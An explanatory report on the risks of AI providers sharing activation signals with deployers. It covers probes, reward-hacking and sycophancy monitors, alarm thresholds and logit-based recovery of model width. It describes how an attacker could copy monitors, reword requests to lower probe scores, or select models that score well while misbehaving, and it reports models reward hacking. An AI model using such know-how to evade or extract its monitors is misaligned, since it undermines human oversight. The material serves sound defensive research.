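# Security risks of giving deployers access to model activation signals

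## What activation signals are and who would receive them

A large language model converts text into long lists of numbers, transforms them through dozens of layers of arithmetic, and converts the result back into text. Researchers call these intermediate numbers activations. An activation signal is anything that the company running a model computes from the activations and passes on to a customer, such as a single warning, a score, or the activations themselves.

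The question of sharing activation signals arises because most businesses rent the strongest models instead of running them. A provider such as OpenAI, Anthropic or Google keeps the model on its own machines and sells access through an API, an interface that lets a customer's software send text and get text back. The customer, or deployer, uses the model to build a product, such as a bank's customer-service agent. If that agent misleads a client, the bank can examine only the text, while the provider can also examine the model's internal state. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni et al., 2026) cites earlier research in which a model's internal state held the right answer to a question while the model gave a wrong one. A provider could run a detector over that internal state and send the bank the result, so that staff can hold back a suspicious reply.

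But anyone posing as a bank also receives whatever the provider sends to banks. How much that matters depends on which signals the provider sends, and the options differ enormously in size.

### From tokens to activations

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of very roughly 100,000 entries. A lookup table gives each token in the text a starting list of numbers. The length of that list is the model's width, which stays the same throughout the model. The examples here use a width of 8,192, which some large models with public weights have.

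Nearly all current language models are transformers, and a transformer layer does two things to each token's list. An attention step pulls in information from the lists of earlier tokens, with more weight on the relevant ones (this is how the list for "it" comes to hold something about whatever "it" refers to). A feed-forward step then processes the token's list by itself. Neither step overwrites the list. Each adds its output to what is already there:

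a = h + attention(h and the earlier tokens' lists)

h_next = a + feedforward(a)

Real models also rescale the numbers between steps, but the adding is the important part. It produces a running total, called the residual stream, that every layer uses and adds to. An activation, h, is the list of numbers in the residual stream for one token after one layer.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final list by a large table of weights, the unembedding matrix, to get one score, called a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called softmax turns the logits into probabilities by raising *e* to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The model draws its next token from those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the procedure. APIs that reveal the probabilities usually return their logarithms, called log-probabilities.

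The model reduces 8,192 numbers to a single word or piece of a word, and much of the information is lost. Fedzechkina and colleagues at Apple measured where this happens. They showed three open models pictures of simple objects and asked questions with one-word answers, such as whether the picture contained a blue sphere. They then trained small classifiers to guess facts about the picture from different stages of the computation. From the residual stream, the classifiers could recover nearly everything, including the colours and number of background objects, which nobody had asked about, though the target object's position was harder. The two highest logits, for "yes" and "no", mostly carried information that would change the answer, such as blur in the image. With more logits, the classifiers could also recover the sphere's size and material and, to some degree, the background. The models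 were fairly small, with 7 to 11 billion parameters, and the answers were one word long, so the exact rate of loss may not carry over to a large model writing an essay. But an observer with signals closer to the raw activations can surely still find more that the reply leaves out.

### Probes, features and descriptions

The simplest tool for getting something useful out of an activation is a linear probe. It computes

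s = w·h + b

where w is a list of weights, one for each number in h, and b is a constant. Multiply each number in h by its weight, add up the products, add b. With a toy activation of three numbers, h = (2, −1, 3), and weights w = (0.5, 1, 0.4), the products are 1, −1 and 1.2. They sum to 1.2, and with b = −0.2 the probe score is 1.0. Geometrically, w is a direction in the space of possible activations and s measures how far h lies along it.

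The weights come from examples. To build a deception probe, a researcher collects texts in which a model deceives and texts in which it does not, runs them all through the model, stores the activations, and adjusts w and b until the scores separate the two sets. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google DeepMind did this to catch requests for help with cyberattacks. Their basic linear probe takes activations from a middle layer, averages w·h over all the tokens of the prompt and adds b. It then converts the result to a score between 0 and 1 and raises an alarm if the score is above a threshold. Google now runs more elaborate misuse probes of this family on the version of Gemini that the public uses.

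Low cost is a large part of the appeal. The model has to compute its activations anyway, so a linear probe adds only about 8,192 multiplications per token, far fewer than running a second language model as a monitor. Kramár and colleagues report that their best probes did about as well as Gemini 2.5 Flash and Pro did when prompted to classify the same requests, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost.

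The way the provider combines token scores can determine whether harmful text is detected. If 50 harmful tokens in a 10,000-token document score 5 and the rest score −1, the average is −0.97, which looks harmless, but the maximum is 5. Kramár and colleagues had a version of this problem with long inputs and moved to designs that pick out the highest-scoring tokens or stretches of text. They also found that probes lose accuracy on kinds of input missing from their training data. A probe can detect that an activation contains information about deception without establishing that the model is acting on it, so a high score is only a reason to investigate.

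Unlike a probe, a sparse autoencoder doesn't require anyone to decide in advance what to look for. Researchers train it to express each activation as a sum of a few entries, called features, from a very large dictionary that it learns during training. Each feature is then named by looking at the texts where it is strongest. One feature might respond to legal language, another to flattery. The names are judgements made by a person or another model, and the dictionary misses some of what the activations represent.

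A model can also be trained to describe its activations in text. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) introduces the idea for a general audience, and Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) give the method in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model learns to describe an activation, and a second copy learns to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards both copies when the rebuilt activation closely matches the original. The reward does not require the description to be true, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn that its details can be false. For example, the description of an activation from a text about a dynasty may name a king whom the text never mentions.

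### The ladder of signals

With these tools, a provider can share signals ranging from a single bit to a very large amount of data. The table below lists them in that order, with ordinary text for comparison. Each figure is an upper limit on the information a signal could carry, before accounting for repetition or noise.

| Signal | What the deployer gets | Rough ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Yes or no, when a score passes a threshold | 1 bit per conversation |
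| One score per conversation | A single rounded number | 8 bits per conversation |
| One score per token | A rounded number for each token | 8 bits per token |
| Many scores | For example, 20 different probes on each token | 160 bits per token |
| Named features or text descriptions | Labels with strengths, or a short passage of prose | About 1,500 bits per token |
| Deployer-supplied probes | Scores from probes that the deployer designed | 8 bits per token for each probe |
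| Raw activations | One layer's full list of numbers | About 131,000 bits per token |
| *Ordinary text, for comparison* | *The token itself* | *About 17 bits per token* |

Picking one token out of 100,000 takes log₂(100,000) bits, or about 16.6. A score rounded to one of 256 values takes 8 bits. One layer of 8,192 numbers at 16 bits each takes 131,072 bits, about 7,900 times as much as the token and 16,384 times as much as the score. For a 1,000-token reply, the activations from a single layer take about 16 megabytes, compared with about 2 kilobytes for the text. The estimates for features and descriptions are rougher. Fifty active features from a dictionary of a million take 1,400 bits, with 20 bits to name each feature and 8 for its strength. A 100-token description takes about 1,660 bits.

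Deployer-supplied probes rank near the top, even though each returns only 8 bits, because the deployer chooses w. If a probe has a weight of 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, the score is the first number in h. By running 8,192 such probes on the same prompt, one for each position, the deployer can recover the entire activation, apart from rounding error. A probe that the provider designed and fixed only reveals the activation's component along one direction, however often it is used.

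The number of bits a signal reveals is a poor measure of danger on its own, partly because some bits are more useful to an attacker than others. One bit showing whether a forbidden request set off an alarm may be worth more to someone probing the safeguards than a thousand bits about grammar. That person can keep asking, and a million requests yield up to a million bits. The danger also depends on whether the recipient has the model's weights. The weights and the text so far fully determine the activations, so someone with both could compute every activation and would learn nothing from receiving them. An attacker without the weights would get new evidence about the model from each list of numbers.

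### Who receives the signals, and what an attacker would want from them

The provider is one of four parties that matter. It holds the weights, designs most of the probes and decides what to share outside the company. It has no need to attack its own model, but it can be careless, for instance by shipping a probe that works badly on the deployer's traffic. It also has a commercial interest in thresholds that make its model look well behaved. An intruder inside the provider's systems could target the weights directly and would have little reason to bother with the signals.

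Deployers are the intended recipients, and the risk they pose is hard to judge. Most are honest businesses, but some accounts will belong to people who signed up to copy the model, and the provider will struggle to tell them from other paying customers. An honest deployer might also carelessly log scores where every contractor can read them. If its API key is stolen, the thief gets whatever signals the deployer gets.

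End users, the people who talk to the bank's agent, would not normally see a signal, but they can often infer one. If the agent hands the conversation to a human each time an alarm goes off, a fraudster who tries twenty phrasings learns which ones trigger it. A deployer might hire an outside firm to monitor the signals. That firm could hold scores and conversations from many deployers, so one break-in or one dishonest employee could expose them all. The firm could also be building its own models.

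In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that outside auditors should get deep access to non-public information, including model internals, but under protections such as on-site work and restrictive confidentiality agreements. A deployer, by contrast, is one of many customers and works under no such supervision.

A hostile recipient might have any of these aims:

- Recover the model's weights, or facts about its design such as its width, in order to run or study it without the provider.
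- Copy its capabilities by distillation, which means training another model on its outputs or internal signals.
- Copy the monitor, so as to test inputs against a private replica that nobody is watching.
- Read hidden text, such as the model's private reasoning or another company's confidential instructions to it.
- Get round safeguards by rewording a forbidden request again and again and keeping the changes that lower the score.
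- Train or select a model that scores well on the monitor while it goes on misbehaving.

A deployer with no hostile intent may try several versions of its agent and keep the one that sets off the fewest alarms. That version may be the best behaved, or it may be the one whose misbehavior the probe is worst at catching.

### What closed models return today

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not appear to offer deployers any signal that they describe as coming from activations. Goodfire's Ember and the research service NDIF have opened up the internals of some models, but those models have public weights, which makes their situation rather different. The three companies return text, plus various extras that already provide some of the same information as activation signals would.

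Providers guard the model's reasoning, the working-out it does before it answers, most closely. OpenAI does not return the raw reasoning of its models. Developers can ask for a summary, and the API can return the reasoning in encrypted form, which the deployer can send back on the next call but cannot read. If the conversation moves to another organisation or a weaker model, the API drops those encrypted items, a rule that OpenAI lists among its safeguards against distillation. OpenAI does disclose the number of reasoning tokens, since customers pay for them. Anthropic's *Thinking*, a developer guide, describes a similar arrangement for Claude. A separate model writes the summary, and newer models, including Claude Fable 5.2, return no reasoning text by default.

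Log-probabilities are the nearest thing to an activation signal that deployers have had. They closely resemble one, because each logit, like a probe score, is the result of multiplying the final activation by one row of weights. Fedzechkina and colleagues write that many leading APIs expose the top 20 log-probabilities, but access has been shrinking for the most capable models. OpenAI's API reference, *Create a model response*, still lists log-probabilities as an option, but its *Using GPT-6* tells developers to remove them from any request that uses reasoning. Reasoning cannot be turned off in GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, though it can be in smaller models such as GPT-6 Luna. GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol also require reasoning, so they presumably return no log-probabilities either.

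Google made a similar change in a more confusing way. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced log-probabilities for Gemini on Google's cloud platform in July 2025. Developers later got an error message that the Gemini 3 and 3.1 Pro previews did not support them, and one developer posted it in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*. In *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, another user, J_Kvt, found that log-probabilities were missing from Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3.6 Flash but worked on the older 2.5 Flash. These are users' reports, and they do not cover Gemini 4.

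Safety notices, by contrast, have become more detailed. When one of Anthropic's safety classifiers blocks a request to Claude, the response can name a category. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists five: cyber harm, biological harm, help with building competing AI models, attempts to extract the model's reasoning, and a general remainder. The competing-models and reasoning-extraction categories correspond directly to two aims in the list above, copying capabilities and reading hidden text. Anthropic also charges for refusals in those two categories and in biology to disrupt large-scale attempts to get round its safeguards, so attackers pay a small amount for these queries even when the model has produced no output.

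Google returns something closer to a score. According to its *Safety and content filters*, each response gets a probability and a severity of harm, both between 0.0 and 1.0. Google rounds each to one decimal place and sorts it into one of four levels, from negligible to high. The eleven possible values hold about 3.5 bits and the four levels hold 2, so both are coarser than the 8-bit score in the table. According to Google's *Safety settings*, the Gemini API blocks content based on probability and ignores severity, so an unlikely but severe harm can get through.

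The closest existing thing to an alarm for deployers is the system described in OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, which checks whether an agent is following its user's instructions when it does something consequential, such as moving sensitive data or deleting files. The monitor reviews the model's reasoning and actions; OpenAI does not mention activations. When the monitor finds a possible problem, it can stop the conversation, and a deployer that has subscribed receives an alert. The alert contains only an identification number, which the deployer uses to fetch a category of concern, the identity of the affected request and sometimes a brief reason. The reason is a description of the category, never a transcript. OpenAI cautions that a flag calls for review and does not prove that the agent disobeyed. It also cautions that the monitor runs alongside the agent, so the action may be over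 before the alert arrives. A provider could send alarms from a probe through the same channel, with little change to the deployer's software.

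## What deployers gain for their own oversight

A bank would subscribe to alarms only if they were right often enough to be worth answering. Researchers have shown that probes can detect a lot with very little compute. But most of the evidence is about how well a probe ranks examples from harmless to harmful, and a probe that ranks them well can still produce alarms that are wrong too often to be useful.

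### What probes can detect

In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag conversations in which a bad answer could do serious harm, such as requests for medical or investment advice. GPT-4o wrote and labelled the training examples, and the probes were trained on the activations these produced in layer 31 of the 80 layers in Llama-3.3-70B, a model with public weights. Their main design, an attention probe, learns one set of weights to score how high-stakes each token looks and another to set how much that token counts towards the total. They tested the probe on six datasets that looked quite unlike the training data, including doctors' notes, texts about mental health and deliberate attempts to provoke harmful replies.

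The probe's average AUROC was above 0.91. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen high-stakes conversation gets a higher score than a randomly chosen low-stakes one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1.0 is perfect. The probe performed roughly as well as language models of 8 to 12 billion parameters that did the same job by reading the text, and it used about a millionth of the computation. Only whoever runs the model can make that saving, so a deployer that wants a second check on every conversation today has to pay for a second model.

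Some of the probe's mistakes would be obvious to any staff member. It gave a high score to a message about collecting a food delivery through the emergency exit, and a low score once the researchers removed the word "emergency". Jokes sometimes lowered the score of a dangerous request. Ethical-sounding language could also cause errors, as in prompts that advocated "responsible money laundering".

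Kramár and colleagues report the error rates of Google DeepMind's cyberattack probes by type of input. The probe they selected wrongly flagged 0.7% of ordinary short prompts and 6.7% of innocent questions about security. It missed 8.6% of plain attack requests, the same share as Gemini 2.5 Flash when prompted to do the same task. But when another model had disguised the requests inside a story, the probe missed 42% and Flash missed 21%. In very long prompts, the basic linear probe missed 99% of the attacks and the selected probe missed 3%. The researchers also used the probe for the clear cases and sent the uncertain ones, about 8% of the total, to Flash. This combination made fewer errors than either did alone, although the error bars are wide.

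Those probes classify what a user is asking for, but deployers often care more about what the model does. The most relevant work on this is *Models know when they’re reward hacking*, published in September 2026 by the interpretability company Goodfire. Reward hacking means getting credit for a task without doing it, for instance by reproducing a remembered solution after being told to work one out. A software firm whose coding agent does this gets code that passes the tests but may not work. Goodfire ran three of the strongest open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max, on three common agent benchmarks and found reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts.

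To find an internal signal for cheating, the researchers collected activations on two groups of simple made-up coding examples and subtracted one group's average from the other's. This gave them a direction in activation space, like the weights of a linear probe. They checked its meaning by searching ordinary internet text for the passages that scored highest. One passage described computers designed to be fast only during speed tests, and another described an image-conversion program that cheated by hiding information it would need later. Goodfire reports that its probes caught cases that language models missed when reading the agent's written reasoning, and that the probes generalised well beyond their training data. The "know" in the title is slightly too strong. A direction that corresponds to the idea of cheating does not establish that the model recognises its own conduct as cheating,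 though this hardly matters to a deployer who only wants to find the bad code.

### Where the deployer is better placed than the provider

A provider that acts on the results of its own probes has to apply much the same standard to every customer, even though a question about lethal doses is routine in a hospital pharmacy's tool and alarming in a homework app.

A few local examples can correct for this. When McKenzie and colleagues added 32 labelled examples from the setting where the probe would be used, its accuracy rose. With enough examples, it outperformed their best monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, though the comparison probably favours the probe because the language models did not get the same extra training. A deployer can find such examples in its own complaints and case files, but it can't train a probe on them without activations. Either the provider trains the probe, or it gives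 the deployer the activations, which are much larger than a score.

Rozenfeld, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2026), in *GAVEL*, propose letting users set their own standards without training anything themselves. They argue that detectors built from broad collections of harmful text raise too many false alarms, such as when a detector trained on hate speech flags harmless discussions of ethnic cultures. They train a classifier to recognise narrow elements of a model's behaviour, such as making a threat or telling someone to click on something, and let users combine these elements into logical rules. Their phishing rule makes the system refuse if the model is creating content that directs the reader to click, to grant something or to give personal information. A bank could write a rule that raises an alarm when its agent handles a payment while posing as a human, since the classifier already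 recognises both elements. The provider would have to either return many scores per token or run the bank's rules itself.

The deployer can also stop an action before it happens. When an agent decides to transfer money, the model only writes a request, and in most products the deployer's own software carries it out. If the provider returned a score with the request, the software could hold the transfer until someone had reviewed it. The provider could hold back a suspicious request too, but it would not know whether €40,000 to a new payee is unusual for this client. OpenAI's separate monitor may send its alert only after the action is over. Reading activations need not add much delay. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) found that capturing one layer of a 7-billion-parameter model added no detectable delay for a single request and 0.067% for eight at once, excluding the time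 to run the probe.

How early a warning can come seems to vary between models. Wilhelm, Wittkopp and Kao (2026), in *Monitoring Emergent Reward Hacking During Generation via Internal Activations*, trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on different amounts of reward hacking and scored each token as it was generated. Scores were highest early in the reasoning for Llama but rose towards the end for Qwen. The monitor's classifications agreed fairly well with GPT-4o's classifications of the finished answers. For models trained on some reward hacking, F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, ranged from 0.76 to 0.96. But each classification used an average over the whole answer or chain of reasoning, so the experiment doesn't show how reliable the monitor would be for stopping a model partway through.

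### Duties under the EU AI Act

Some deployers will soon have a legal reason to want better oversight. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act places duties on organisations that use high-risk AI systems, a category that includes most systems for screening job applicants or assessing people's creditworthiness. An employer that uses such a system must:

- follow the instructions for use, and give the job of overseeing the system to people with the competence, training and authority to do it;
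- monitor the system in operation, and keep the automatic logs under its control for at least six months;
- suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that the system puts health, safety or fundamental rights at risk;
- report serious incidents.

These duties do not apply yet because an amendment called the Digital Omnibus, in force since July 27, 2026, postponed them. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for the uses that the Act lists, such as hiring and credit, and August 2, 2028 for AI inside products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

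The Act uses "deployer" more narrowly than people in the industry do, to mean whoever uses an AI system in their work. A company that builds a hiring tool on a rented model and puts it into service under its own name is normally the tool's "provider" and has heavier duties, including designing the tool so that people can oversee it. Article 25 requires such a company to have a written agreement with its suppliers covering the information and technical access it needs to comply. The company can ask for activation signals as part of that agreement, but it has no right to any particular signal.

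The Act doesn't mention activations, and a company could meet these duties without seeing a probe score. Scores could help the people in charge of oversight decide which cases to read. But an employer with three months of high scores in its logs would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect a problem.

### Whether the original activations are necessary

Text and weights fully determine a model's activations, but a deployer of a closed model lacks the weights and usually can't see the model's reasoning, so activations can give it information it doesn't already have. Even with complete information, a monitor has to find the relevant pattern, which may be far easier in the activations than in the words. Only experiments can determine how much accuracy a monitor loses without activations.

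The most careful experiment so far, *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit From Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, October 2026), tested whether a monitor needs the activations from the very run in which the model misbehaved. Its main task concerned sycophancy, the habit of telling users what they want to hear. A model read anecdotes from a forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong, and answered A or B, once with a hint about the user's own opinion and once without. Among the cases where the model's answer matched the hint, the monitor had to identify those in which the hint had changed the answer. The transcript alone doesn't show which these are, since the model might have given the same answer without the hint.

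The monitor was a small set of extra weights attached to the model. After the conversation, the researchers added a question, roughly "would the answer have changed without the hint?" The extra weights switched on only then. The researchers had trained them to answer yes or no from the internal states left by the conversation.

The researchers then made three altered versions of every conversation, each of which produced different activations:

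- **Paraphrased.** GPT-5.4-nano reworded the anecdote and kept its meaning.
- **Serialized.** The words stayed the same, but the whole exchange, including the model's answer, went into a single user message with tags to mark the parts.
- **System-prompted.** Words and format both stayed the same, with an opening instruction that described the conversation as a replay of an earlier run.

Each version had its own monitor, trained to predict what had happened in the original run. If the original activations held information that the other three versions lacked, the monitors trained on those versions would do clearly worse. The table gives AUROC on the sycophancy task for the four models.

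| What the prediction used | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B | Gemma-4-12B | Gemma-4-31B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| System-prompted | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Serialized | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Gap between the log-probabilities of A and B | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |
| The model's own reply to the question, with no training | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.80 |

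The original activations performed slightly better every time, leading the best altered version by 0.004 to 0.014, though for Gemma-4-12B the lead was too small to tell apart from zero. The lead over the paraphrased version was much larger, at 0.067 to 0.102, so the exact words evidently matter more than the format. In a second task, an agent had to accept or reject a code change, and the data it retrieved contained a planted instruction to accept. Oldfield and colleagues could run this only on the two smaller models, because the larger ones nearly always accepted or nearly always refused. The lead over the best altered version was again about 0.01.

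The log-probability gap needs no probe, only a number that some APIs still return. It did almost as well as the trained monitors on sycophancy. On the code task, it scored 0.82 for Gemma-4-12B, slightly above the original activations, but 0.56 for Qwen3-14B, which is close to chance. A deployer who relied on it would have to test it for each model and task.

The original activations helped more in cases where rewording the anecdote changed whether the hint made a difference. Each model's test set had between 126 and 172 of these cases, and every method did worse on them than on the rest. The log-probability gap scored up to 0.275 lower, while the monitors with the original activations kept the best average for all four models, often by a comparatively wide margin. The model was presumably close to undecided in these cases, and a company worried about sycophancy might care about them most.

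All three altered versions still went through the same model, so the result is mainly useful to providers. A provider could store only transcripts and replay them through the model when it wanted to run a new monitor, and it would lose very little. A deployer of a closed model cannot do this. The models also answered with a single letter and had reasoning switched off, which is very different from an agent working for an hour.

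### Substitutes that need no activations from the provider

A deployer can already use a second model to read its transcripts, which is a strong alternative to monitoring activations. At a 1% false-alarm rate, McKenzie and colleagues' best language model caught 55% of high-stakes conversations, while their best activation probe caught 43%. The monitoring model can be less capable than the model it checks. In *CoT Monitoring*, a 2025 OpenAI paper, GPT-4o effectively monitored a much stronger reasoning model. But GPT-4o could read that model's full reasoning, and OpenAI and Anthropic now withhold their models' full reasoning from deployers.

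Even cruder tools can do well if trained on labelled examples. In an Alignment Forum post, Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues compared probes with language-model monitors and with TF-IDF, which weighs how often each word appears. Probes and TF-IDF both beat the language models on average, though the average covers only seven samples.

Gao tested whether activations add anything to a text monitor. On McKenzie and colleagues' data, a text-only monitor caught 38% of cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms, and adding activations raised that to 64%. For predicting whether a small Llama model would refuse a request, the rise was from 61% to 72%, although there the text monitor had help from a 14-billion-parameter model. In the third test, the monitor had to predict whether an agent would obey a malicious instruction planted in a web page, email or other tool result that the agent had just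 read. Activations gave no benefit there, but the text monitor caught only two of the 38 bad cases and the combined monitor caught one, so both were nearly useless at that threshold and little can be concluded from comparing them.

Another option is to feed the transcript to an open-weight model and read that model's activations. This should work reasonably well for judging what a user wants, because the evidence is in the text. Judging what the closed model is doing is harder, since the open model may process the same text differently. Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues measured this difference in *Surrogate Fidelity* (Meta, June 2026). They asked eleven models, some open and some closed, yes-or-no questions about short passages and recorded how strongly each model leaned towards yes. They then deleted one sentence at a time and recorded how far the answer shifted, which shows how much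 the model relied on that sentence.

For pairs of one open and one closed model, the open model's leaning accounted for a median of 67% of the variation in the closed model's leaning. For the effect of deleting a sentence, the median was 40%. So models that agree on an answer often rely on different parts of the text to reach it. These figures somewhat exaggerate the difference, because models that are usually right will agree for that reason alone. Among questions with the same correct answer, the gap largely disappeared, and both figures were between 40% and 50% across all pairs.

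A stand-in is more reliable on some inputs than others. Qwen 2.5-14B identified the sentence that mattered most to GPT-4o 82% of the time when a single sentence strongly supported the answer, and 47% of the time on the remaining questions. Chlenski and colleagues recommend measuring how well the stand-in matches the closed model for each purpose. This is sensible advice, but many deployers can't follow it because it requires log-probabilities from the closed model. The researchers had to leave out Claude and the GPT-5 family because those models don't return them. They also did not test whether a monitor built on the stand-in would catch the closed model misbehaving.

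Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, move the probe from one model to another. Normally this fails, because two models can store the same information along different directions and in lists of different lengths. Their solution is to describe each activation by its position relative to a fixed set of example texts, called anchors. They run the anchors through both models. For a new text with activation h, they compute its angle to the activation a of each anchor:

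angle = arccos( h·a / (|h| |a|) )

If h = (1, 1) and the two anchors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), both angles are 45 degrees. Rotate all three lists together and every number changes, but the angles stay at 45 degrees. With 300 anchors, each text becomes a list of 300 angles in any model, whatever its width, and a probe trained on one model's angles can read another's. (In practice they join the activations of all the layers into one long list first, so nobody has to decide which layer in one model matches which in the other.)

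On average, the transferred probes kept at least 85% of their AUROC advantage over random guessing, which scores 0.5. In one safety test, AUROC fell from 0.95 on the probe's own model to 0.86 on another. Some transfers failed completely. Transferred probes that predicted whether a model would get a maths problem right scored 0.52 on GPT-OSS-20B, OpenAI's open model. A probe trained on that model reached nearly 0.79, so its activations did contain the relevant information.

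With this method, a deployer could build the probe itself, though the provider would still have to compute the angles inside the closed model. A hospital could train a probe on an open model, using patient records that never leave the building, and give the provider only the finished probe and a set of anchor texts. Someone would still need labelled cases from the closed model to check whether the transfer had worked.

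### From a score to an alarm

Suppose the bank's agent handles 100,000 conversations a day and misleads the client in 100 of them. A probe that performs like McKenzie and colleagues' best one would catch 43% of the misleading conversations and falsely flag 1% of the harmless ones. Each day, it would catch 43 misleading conversations, miss 57, and flag 999 harmless ones. About 4% of the 1,042 alarms would be real, and reviewing them all at three minutes each would take staff 52 hours a day.

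The share of alarms that are real is

pT / (pT + (1 − p)F)

where p is the fraction of conversations that are bad, T the fraction of those that the probe catches, and F the false-alarm rate. In the datasets that McKenzie and colleagues used for testing, half the examples were high-stakes. With p = 0.5, the same probe would be right in about 98% of its alarms. Goodfire's probes also have an easy time in this respect, since half or more of the attempts they looked at involved reward hacking.

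A second check can greatly reduce the number of false alarms. Suppose a language model reads the 1,042 flagged conversations and dismisses 95% of the false alarms while keeping 90% of the real ones. Staff would then have about 89 alarms a day to review, of which 39 would be real. This example uses invented percentages and assumes that the two monitors don't make the same mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues found that adding even a weak language model to a probe improved results, which suggests that the two make at least some different mistakes.

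None of this shows up in AUROC, because it averages over every possible threshold, including ones that would flag a third of all traffic. In Gao's test with planted instructions, one probe had an AUROC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 bad cases at a threshold meant to allow 5% false alarms. Other monitors, with thresholds meant to allow 10%, had false alarm rates of 19% to 20% on new data. Gao had planned for 40 bad cases, but two more would hardly have changed the probe's result.

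False alarms are a bigger problem with agents, because each step can trigger one. If the false alarm rate is 5% per step and the steps are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm is 40% over ten steps (1 − 0.95¹⁰) and 64% over twenty. A bank that wants at most 1% of its harmless twenty-step tasks to set off an alarm needs a rate of about 0.05% per step.

To set a threshold, the deployer needs scores from conversations it knows to be harmless. One simple rule is to use the highest score among m such conversations as the threshold. The chance that the true false-alarm rate is still above 5% is then 0.95 to the power m, which drops below 5% at m = 59. By the same calculation, a false-alarm limit of 1% requires 299 harmless conversations and a limit of 0.1% requires 2,995. Gao's fourth test, which used a web-browsing agent, had only 23 independent harmless cases for setting a threshold,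 so the procedure did not set one.

The bank could collect 2,995 conversations in a morning. Checking that they are harmless would take longer, and at a rate of 1 in 1,000, about three of them won't be. One misleading conversation with a high score would raise the threshold and let similar ones through. The bank would also need to collect and check conversations again whenever the provider updates the model, because new activations can shift every score. Scores also vary slightly from run to run, even without an update. Bakker and Louizos found that their angle-based probes held up better after updates than ordinary probes did.

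Someone also has to decide how to weigh false alarms against missed attacks. Kramár and colleagues at Google chose their thresholds by giving the false-alarm rate on ordinary traffic ten times the weight of the missed-attack rate, which makes sense for a product with a huge number of innocent users. A bank might want to give missed attacks more weight for large transfers, but use a weighting close to Google's for questions about opening hours. It can't make these choices if the provider sends only yes-or-no alarms at a threshold the provider has set.

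## Recovering a model's weights and architecture

A bank that wants to set its own thresholds needs probe scores instead of alarms, and one with its own definition of a misleading answer may want to design its own probes. Either request requires the provider to release more numbers, and the worst thing a customer could do with them is reconstruct the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without paying, train away its safeguards and look for weaknesses without being monitored. Researchers have already recovered a layer of a commercial model through its ordinary API, but the mathematics they used also puts a firm limit on what a few probe scores can reveal.

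### Why logits reveal a model's width

The unembedding matrix W has one row for each token, and multiplying it by the final activation h gives the logits:

logits = W·h

In a model with a width of 8,192 and a vocabulary of 100,000, the final layer computes 100,000 logits from 8,192 numbers. The logits therefore can't all vary independently, and many linear relations hold among them. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used those relations to measure a model's width from its API outputs.

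Suppose a toy model has a width of 2, a vocabulary of three tokens, and a matrix W with rows (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). An activation of (2, 1) gives the logits (2, 1, 3), and an activation of (1, 3) gives (1, 3, 4). If a third prompt gives (3, −1, 2), an observer who has never seen W or the activations can notice that this response is twice the first minus the second. Every later response will also be a mixture of the first two. The rank is the largest number of responses that can be collected without any being a mixture of the others. Here it is 2, which equals the width.

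For a real model, put the responses to n prompts side by side in a table Q, with one column per prompt. Then

Q = W·H

where H holds the n final activations, also one per column. The rank of a product can't be higher than the rank of either factor, and H has only 8,192 rows. So Q has a rank of at most 8,192, however many prompts the observer sends. If the activations vary in every direction and W has no redundant columns, the rank is exactly 8,192. An observer with 10,000 responses would find that 1,808 of them added nothing new.

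Counting independent responses fails in practice because rounding errors make every response look independent of the others. Carlini and colleagues instead used a singular value decomposition, which splits Q into independent patterns and gives each one a size, called its singular value. Genuine patterns have large singular values and patterns due to rounding have tiny ones, so the width is the number of singular values before a sudden drop. On Pythia-1.4B, an open research model with a width of 2,048, the drop came at 2,047. On LLaMA 65B, the largest model they tested this way, the estimate was within two of the true width of 8,192. The one apparent failure was GPT-2 Small, which has a width of 768 but measured 757. They found that the model effectively uses only 757 of its dimensions.

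The observer doesn't need all 100,000 logits, either. Any fixed set of tokens will do if it is larger than the width.

The same decomposition recovers most of what there is to know about W. Written out, it is Q = U·Σ·Vᵀ, with the singular values in Σ. After the observer discards the rounding patterns, U·Σ equals W·G, where G is an unknown square matrix with 8,192 rows and columns. No number of further logits can reveal G, because

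(W·G)·(G⁻¹·h) = W·h

A model with weights W·G and activations G⁻¹·h would return exactly the same logits as the real one. The observer therefore knows W only up to a change of basis, meaning that they have the right layer but in a different coordinate system from the provider's.

### What the last layer cost in 2024

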